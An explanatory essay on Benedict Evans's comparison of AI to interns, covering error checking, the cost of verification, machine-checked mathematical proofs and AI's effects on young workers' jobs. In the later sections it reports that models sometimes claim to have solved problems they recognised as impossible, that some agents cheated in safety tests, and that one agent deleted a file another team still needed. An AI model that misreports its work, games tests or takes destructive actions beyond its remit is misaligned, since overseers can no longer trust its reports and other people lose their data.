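This objection has limits. Schneier and Sanders themselves noted that some apparently strange behaviour is quite human, because rewording a question changes the results of opinion polls just as it can change a language model's answer. The errors in Evans's examples also follow a pattern. The turbine system would fail in the same way every time, and an engineer who knew about the sensors could predict it. But the objection is right that it is dangerous to supervise software as one would an intern. If the call centre's system has learned that loud means angry, it will miss customers who are quietly furious, and supervisors who hear only the flagged calls will never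 find out. In the illustration, they would have to play about 940 unflagged calls to find one the system missed.

Schneier and Sanders suggested asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. Few people would put up with being questioned this way. The method can expose an error that comes and goes, but it is less useful against a shortcut, because a system that relies on the wrong clue may give the same wrong answer each time.

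Evans was less worried that machine learning needed new kinds of checks. He expected its biases to be about as easy to discover and fix as earlier problems with databases and bureaucracies, and pointed out that organisations are hard to audit too. NASA lost two space shuttles for very similar reasons, despite a full investigation after the first loss. For practical advice, he used the comparison with a dog, which is much better than a person at finding drugs, but "you wouldn't convict someone on a dog's evidence". He thought harm was most likely to come from a contractor that assembled a system it did not understand and sold it to a buyer who asked no questions. The buyer would tell low-paid staff to always follow the "AI". In the call centre, that would mean treating all 58,500 flagged callers as angry, although 49,500 of them were not.

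## Interns who can write: the metaphor applied to generative AI, 2022 to 2026

The interns in Evans's 2018 metaphor sorted things. They could decide whether a call was angry, for example, and a supervisor could check the decision by listening to the call. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, writes whole documents, and a mistake can be anywhere in them. Evans kept the metaphor, though over the next few years he described the intern as older.

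### A ten-year-old in the library

In December 2022, Evans asked ChatGPT for a biography of himself. It described him as working at Andreessen Horowitz, which he had left, and falsely claimed that he had worked at the consultancy Bain, founded a company and written some books. He still thought it was an extremely accurate picture of what biographies of people like him tend to contain. ChatGPT generates text that fits patterns, and a plausible job fits them as well as a real one.

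How much an error matters depends on the request. Evans imagined asking for a scene from the film *Alien* as directed by Wes Anderson. If the result were 92% accurate, nobody would complain that Sigourney Weaver had the wrong hair. But a contract or a piece of JavaScript that is 98% right may not work at all. Evans wanted companies to move from asking what they could turn into pattern recognition to asking what they could turn into pattern generation, and how much error each use could tolerate.

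Evans compared the new systems to a ten-year-old who has read every book in the library and can repeat them, "but a little garbled". The child doesn't realise that Jonathan Swift was joking in *A Modest Proposal*, the 1729 satire that recommends the Irish poor sell their children as food. The systems he had compared to ten-year-olds in 2018 needed thousands of labelled examples to learn one narrow skill, whereas the new ones will attempt almost anything, which makes their mistakes harder to predict.

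Evans also doubted that such systems could be original in the way that matters most. A million monkeys with typewriters might eventually produce Shakespeare, but they would have no way of knowing which pages were good. AlphaGo had "automated, scalable feedback" from the games it played. A music system could make more disco, or even punk if somebody described punk to it, but it would have no such feedback to show that listeners were ready for a change.

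### "But you have to check"

By July 2023 Evans's metaphor had changed from a child to an undergraduate or an intern. He wrote that the last wave of machine learning had supplied interns who could read anything, and that now there were interns "that can write anything for you, but you have to check".

His reason was that people misunderstand what they are asking for. ChatGPT answers a question with the sort of answer people would probably give to a question like that. When Evans asked GPT-4 for his biography more than once, it variously gave his university as Cambridge, Oxford and the London School of Economics, but never MIT. A lawyer who did not understand this had asked ChatGPT for precedents, received text that looked like precedents, and got into trouble as a result.

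Evans did not work out how much checking a company can afford, but the calculation is short. If the draft itself costs almost nothing, using it saves time when

time to check + (chance of redoing the job × time to do the job) < time to do the job.

Suppose a person can write a document in 60 minutes, and one AI draft in five is so bad that the person has to start again. Rewriting then adds an average of 12 minutes per document (20% of 60). If checking the draft takes 15 minutes, the document takes 27 minutes on average, less than half the original time. If checking takes 55 minutes, the average rises to 67 minutes, longer than writing the document without AI. Using AI saves time only if checking takes less than 48 minutes.

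This assumes that the check catches every bad draft. If the 15-minute check catches only three in four, the person redoes 15% of the documents, which adds 9 minutes on average, and sends out 5% with an unnoticed error. If each of those errors takes 12 hours to fix, they add another 36 minutes per document on average, which brings the total back to 60 minutes and eliminates the saving.

How long a check takes also depends on what the checker is looking for. The lawyer could have checked in minutes whether each case existed, but he might have had to redo the research to find out whether the draft had missed a better one.

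If nobody was doing the work before, AI can't save 60 minutes on it. A company that never listened to its calls has to ask whether the results are worth the effort of checking them. Evans became more interested in such new uses. In *Are better models better?*, quoted by Willison (2025), he argued that a new technology often does the old job badly at first but matters because it does something else. He asked where generative AI's error rate might be "a feature, not a bug".

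### Fewer mistakes, but no end to checking

Models now make far fewer mistakes than they did in 2023, but a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models three times on each of 226 questions about how land had changed over four decades of satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 questions correctly all three times, the most of any model. It answered 13 correctly only some of the time and got 20 wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna answered just 42 correctly every time and 100 only some of the time. Asking again, as Schneier and Sanders recommended, could therefore expose the 13 questions that Opus 5.5 answered inconsistently, but perhaps not the 20 it always got wrong.

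The person in charge also cannot rely on the model to report its own failures. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models can recognise that a problem has no solution and still report that they have solved it.

Better models also save less time than their error rates suggest. In the example above, even if no draft ever needed redoing, the 55-minute check would limit the saving to five minutes. Once errors are rare, nearly all the remaining time goes to checking, so companies save time mainly by checking faster or less often. Checking less often is sensible when a missed error would do little harm, as with the *Alien* scene, but Evans's rule still applies to a contract.

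The metaphor also assumes that the intern is trying to do what the manager wants. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security start-up Gray Swan's record of its own safety tests, reports that agents running GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes an agent that freed up shared storage by deleting a file another team was still using. A manager therefore needs to check both the result and how the agent produced it.

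### Many 25-year-olds, but no partner

In his June 2025 newsletter column "Automating associates", Evans (2025) raised the intern's age again. He wrote that language models could create as well as recognise, and that agents might let them do much more complex things. But he saw progress in only one direction: "it's a lot of 25-year-olds, but not a partner or a VP."

In mathematics, this limit lasted little more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in the same month Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime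 numbers are distributed. The world's most senior mathematicians had failed to solve any of these problems.

Evans had a better guide than age in his May 2026 presentation. He wrote that older software could automate anything people can describe in logical steps, and that AI adds two categories: anything with enough training data, and anything "where verification is scalable". The second category covers all three results, because each has a version that a computer can check.

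The Riemann proof shows how much difference this makes. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. (Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.) At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need almost nine working years to read the first version. With Lean, nobody has to. The software rejects wrong attempts, so thousands can fail as long as one succeeds. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but it is much shorter than the proof.

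These results suggest that Evans's ceiling depends on how easily someone can check the work rather than how senior a person would have to be to do it. A law firm partner's advice may be hard to automate because nobody can quickly tell whether it was good, and the client might not find out for five years, or ever. Evans came close to this in May when he separated the task, such as writing the code or building the spreadsheet, from the job, which needs "Implicit knowledge, opinion, taste, ideas". A model can supply what most people would say. Applying his point about punk to office work, Evans thought the hard part was finding what is new and different, including ideas that sound stupid to most people.

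Open-ended work still seems harder for the models. Hong found that the two strongest fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This was one organisation's trial, and the next models may pass it, but difficulty with open-ended work fits the pattern better than a general limit at the level of a 25-year-old.

The May presentation also has a slide that reads only "AI gives you infinite interns". On the next slide, Evans asked what a company would do with a million interns, or with one intern who was a million times faster. He had drawn the same distinction in 2018, but he added questions that the earlier systems could not have answered, such as what customers had complained about most in the past six months and which price changes would stop more of them from leaving.

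A manager can check the list of complaints by listening to a sample of calls. The pricing advice is much harder to check, because the company would have to change its prices and wait, and customers might leave or stay for other reasons. Evans gave no evidence of how well AI answers either question. A company would be wise to trust the list of complaints sooner than the pricing advice, even if the same model wrote both.

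### Where the partners will come from

In July 2023 Evans used the Jevons paradox to argue that companies need not employ fewer people if machines do the work of interns. British engineers expected more efficient steam engines to save coal, but Jevons, a 19th-century economist, argued that the engines would be cheaper to run, so people would use more of them, for more purposes, and burn more coal. Evans thought office work had followed the same pattern for 150 years. A clerk with a typewriter and carbon paper could produce more than ten times as much as one with a pen, and companies hired far more clerks. Accounting employment also rose after the spreadsheet arrived.

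Whether the paradox occurs depends on demand. With the 15-minute check, one person can produce about 2.2 times as many documents as before. The company will need the same number of people only if it wants 2.2 times as many documents. Evans allowed for both outcomes in his May presentation. Otis launched an automatic lift in 1950, and the job of lift attendant "became a button", whereas accountants' work changed with each new machine. He left open which of these would happen to the two million people who work in outsourcing in the Philippines.

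Evans also considered a more basic objection, that a system with no error rate might do everything a person can. In that case, instead of one accountant with Excel doing the work of ten, "you might just have the machine". He replied that no such system existed and that arguments about it tend to become circular. His forecast therefore depends on people still being needed, and in work that software can check, they are already needed less than they were in 2023.

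Even if the total amount of work grows, it may go to different people. Young lawyers and bankers spend much of their first jobs being paid to learn, so Evans considered in his column where future partners would come from if firms no longer needed associates.

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its monthly records to track employment in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces people's work instead of helping them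 do it.

The researchers revised the study in August 2026. According to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the gap by a simpler measure had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly because companies were hiring fewer young people. The figure compares employment of young people in exposed occupations with that of people the same age in less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. The study found no broad loss of jobs across the economy.

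Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. The revised study lists reasons for caution, as 冷眸 reported. The gap shrinks after the researchers account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) suggests that companies may also be hiring fewer people now because they hired too many after the pandemic.

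Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in a US government household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

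Both findings could be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop is missing from the payroll figures for programmers, but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also studied graduates as a whole, including many whose work is barely exposed to AI. Together, the two studies suggest that young people are losing ground in some occupations, but that this has not yet produced a general rise in graduate unemployment. AI is a plausible cause, but neither study shows how much of the change it explains.

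Evans answered the question about careers with an old joke of his, that junior investment bankers worked really long hours before Excel. They still work long hours with it. He asked how much of the old work that juniors were paid to learn from had been replaced by new work of the same kind. This is a good question, but he offered no figures, and the comparison with Excel may be too comforting. Excel took over the arithmetic, whereas language models take over searches and first drafts, the low-risk tasks on which, as 冷眸 argued, beginners develop judgement.

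Beginners could be paid to learn by checking the models' drafts. But checking a contract properly takes much of the knowledge that young lawyers used to gain by drafting contracts themselves. If firms hire too few beginners, the shortage of experienced people will appear only years later, so the current payroll figures cannot show whether firms are hiring enough.

Evans was more interested in what would happen to the firms. A firm that charges by the hour might do twice the work with a tenth of the people and keep the same percentage margin, but earn much less in total. He also expected new competitors. The cost of printing and delivery had protected newspapers from rivals until the internet removed it, although newspapers thought of their business as journalism. The need to recruit and manage many associates may protect law firms and consultancies in the same way. If so, a few experts could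 now set up on their own without associates.

Those experts would still have had to learn the work somewhere. Evans pointed out that a firm with 500 associates and ten partners could never make partners of the other 490, and asked where they had gone. Some presumably took their training to clients and smaller firms, which would have to train their own people if the large firms stopped hiring associates.
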